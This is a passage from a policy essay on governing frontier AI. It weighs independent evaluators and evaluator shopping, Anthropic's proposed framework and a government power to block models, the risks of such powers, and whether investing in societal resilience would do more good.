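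The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills because national and international standards are still developing and a separate state system could add to the confusion. The concern is fair, but the state has more than a year to align its rules with other standards before it certifies anyone.

Money is a bigger problem for private verifiers. Stan reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators used a model from the same family as the agents they were investigating. CAISI's whole appropriation would cover model access for about 25 such inquiries, so a small non-profit that refused a developer's help might be unable to do the work.

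The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) suggests paying auditors from a common fund. A federal clearinghouse would accredit them, collect fees from companies and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal favours private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would itself be federal, so the same decisions could expose it to political pressure. The fees would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad audit could stay out unless a law or its customers required an audit.

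Neutral assignment would still be a large improvement. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 70 percent chance of spotting a certain danger. If the clearinghouse picks one at random, the danger goes unnoticed 30 percent of the time. If a company can privately consult all five and hire one that found nothing, it goes unnoticed

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83 percent

of the time. Anthropic, which calls this "evaluator shopping", suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

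Companies will keep testing their own models whatever governments do. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments complement internal ones but can't replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. Its members benefit from that view, but it is correct, because a company's staff can test a model every day during training, which no outsider is likely to do. But if governments relied mainly on companies' results, they would repeat the FAA's mistake of relying too heavily on Boeing's engineers.

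The most sensible arrangement is probably for companies to test continuously, randomly assigned outside assessors to check them every quarter, and a government team to run classified tests and audit the assessors. Without that team, officials could not tell a good assessment from a bad one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. That could easily happen if a company could use a certificate as a defence in court.

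### Amodei's case for a power to block models

In June 2026 Amodei argued that publishing safety information was no longer enough. A few years earlier, AI models could barely write code, but by then Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei expects such abilities to keep growing. Laws that only make a company describe its safety practices would still let it release a model that had done badly in tests. He therefore wants outsiders to assess frontier models and the government to be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks.

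Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes detailed rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would publish a risk report at least every six months, which would also cover any internal model substantially riskier than those it sells. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, get access to the company's most capable models and publish a review.

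Under one option in the framework, a government agency could act in four situations:

- The company has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the model's safeguards in place.

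The agency could then seek fines or stop the company from releasing further models until it had corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. Anthropic also lists limits on these powers that lawmakers could combine. The agency might have to sue instead of issuing orders itself, and it might be barred from acting on its own view of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could appeal quickly. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a temporary restriction that lapsed unless a court upheld it.

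With these limits in place, the Commerce Department could hardly have issued its order of 12 June. Officials would have needed a finding from an evaluator and would have had to explain why GPT-5.5 could stay online. Rozenshtein similarly argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process.

Banning the agency from acting on its own judgement may restrict it too much. If the NSA found a danger the evaluator had missed, the agency could do nothing until somebody wrote another assessment. An emergency exception would solve this, provided it expired quickly. Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident also closely follows California's, so a company could again argue that it did not have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

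### How strong powers go wrong

| Risk | Why it is realistic | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Political favouritism | A judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism | Written criteria, published reasons, judicial review |
| Capture by industry | Developers fund testers, give them access and may later hire them | Separation of tester from decision-maker, pooled funding, a waiting period before testers join a developer |
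| Leaks of weights or test results | Outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials | Testing on the developer's servers, security inspections, deadlines for deleting data |
| Entrenchment of large firms | Large firms can help write tests that suit them | Exemptions for small firms, public comment on criteria, reports to legislators on how long each approval took |
| Surveillance | Detecting misuse gives officials a reason to ask for people's conversations | Warrants, deletion deadlines, yearly reports to legislators on every type of request |

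Separating the tester from the decision-maker helps only if the tester can publish its findings. If CAISI reports that a model is safe and a minister bans it anyway, the public should be able to see both the finding and the minister's reasons. The minister may have a good reason, such as intelligence about a planned attack, and could show the secret part of it to a judge. The tester could publish its conclusion without including working attack code.

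Time limits would have made a large difference in June 2026. If orders like the Commerce Department's had expired after seven days without a judge's approval, the department would have had to present its evidence by 19 June. Judges may know little about jailbreaks, so they would need an independent technical adviser. A short deadline could also lead officials to bring a weak case and lose, which would put a dangerous model back online. That risk is acceptable because officials can use this emergency power before they have proof.

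A sensible plan for detecting misuse could lead to surveillance. Anthropic wants a government intelligence unit to combine developers' reports of misuse with official reports and data from victims, and wants companies to keep records for a short time for the unit to use. The unit could collect attack methods and details of banned accounts without receiving everyone's conversations. A legislature should write that limit into law, because officials will find reasons to ask for more data after the next big attack.

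Testers are a security risk, because they may have a dangerous model with its safeguards turned off. Anthropic would require them to have protections that match the harm a thief could do with the model. This makes testing more expensive and will exclude some university groups. Those groups could still study a model's public version, which needs much less protection.

### Would resilience be a better investment?

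Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, makes a strong case for preferring resilience to restrictions on model releases. They wrote it before Executive Order 14409.

They want strong justification for government action that restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens companies for what criminals might do, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order did all three. They also think restrictions would keep expanding. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep an ability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models too, then perhaps access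 to hosted models and the movement of researchers. It would face the same demands with the next powerful technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical example is software that automatically searches other programs for flaws. Such tools have long outperformed people at parts of this work, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems and had the money to run the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful and that teenagers once knocked major shopping sites offline. They also accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

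Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They have founded STABL, a research organisation that will work on resilience among other things. They favour a broad range of defences, so their position leaves room for some controls on models.

A delay of a few months can be valuable, which weakens the argument about timing. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before a Chinese open model had similarly strong abilities. But if a water utility needs 18 months to replace its controllers, a six-month delay covers a third of the work, and only if the utility starts on the first day. Restrictions help much less if governments haven't already paid for the repairs.

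Resilience also helps against attackers whom no regulator can reach, whether they use Claude, a stolen model or no AI at all. Anthropic devotes half of its framework to resilience. It proposes sending engineers to water utilities and regional hospitals, stockpiling spare industrial controllers, and increasing the government's capacity to handle reports of software flaws by a factor of 10 to 100. To protect against biological attacks, it proposes requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders and customers, and stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers.

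Many of these measures take years, and they protect some people much better than others. Software companies can send out a fix within days, but there is no equally fast way to protect people against a new virus. The case for blocking a model is therefore stronger if the model would help someone cause a pandemic than if it finds flaws in web browsers. *Will AI Resilience Protect Developing Nations*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that most developing countries lack the institutions to adapt to powerful, insecure AI by 2030, so well-defended rich countries can't use their own resilience to justify careless releases. The argument is persuasive because a model released in California can be used against a hospital in Malawi.

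Rich countries have gaps in capacity too. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. A utility could fix every flaw in its old software while becoming dependent on an AI model that may stop working without notice.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments neglect resilience because it needs money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, while an order against an AI company needs only the executive branch and puts the cost on somebody else. That makes restrictions tempting even when resilience would do more good, and governments that reject restrictions may not build resilience either.

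### Who benefits from each proposal?

Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argues in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that Amodei's rules would entrench Anthropic. Only rich companies could afford the tests, he writes, and restrictions on open models would push customers towards hosted ones like Claude. His example of a ten-person start-up is unconvincing, because such a company would almost certainly fall below Anthropic's thresholds. His point about open models is much stronger, because an agency would have good reason to judge a company that publishes its weights more strictly than Anthropic, which can switch its models off.

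The thresholds also create a gap, because a company with modest revenue and research spending could train a dangerous model cheaply and escape the rules. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually be better than one based on training costs. That would catch more dangerous models but also more small companies, which would strengthen Miller's objection.

According to Woollaston's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026), OpenAI supported both California laws, and its foundation has pledged $25 billion to make society more resilient to AI. Spending on resilience could save many lives, and it leaves OpenAI free to release its models. Legislators could use the money without letting the foundation decide which dangers matter, for example by having public health and cybersecurity agencies choose the projects.
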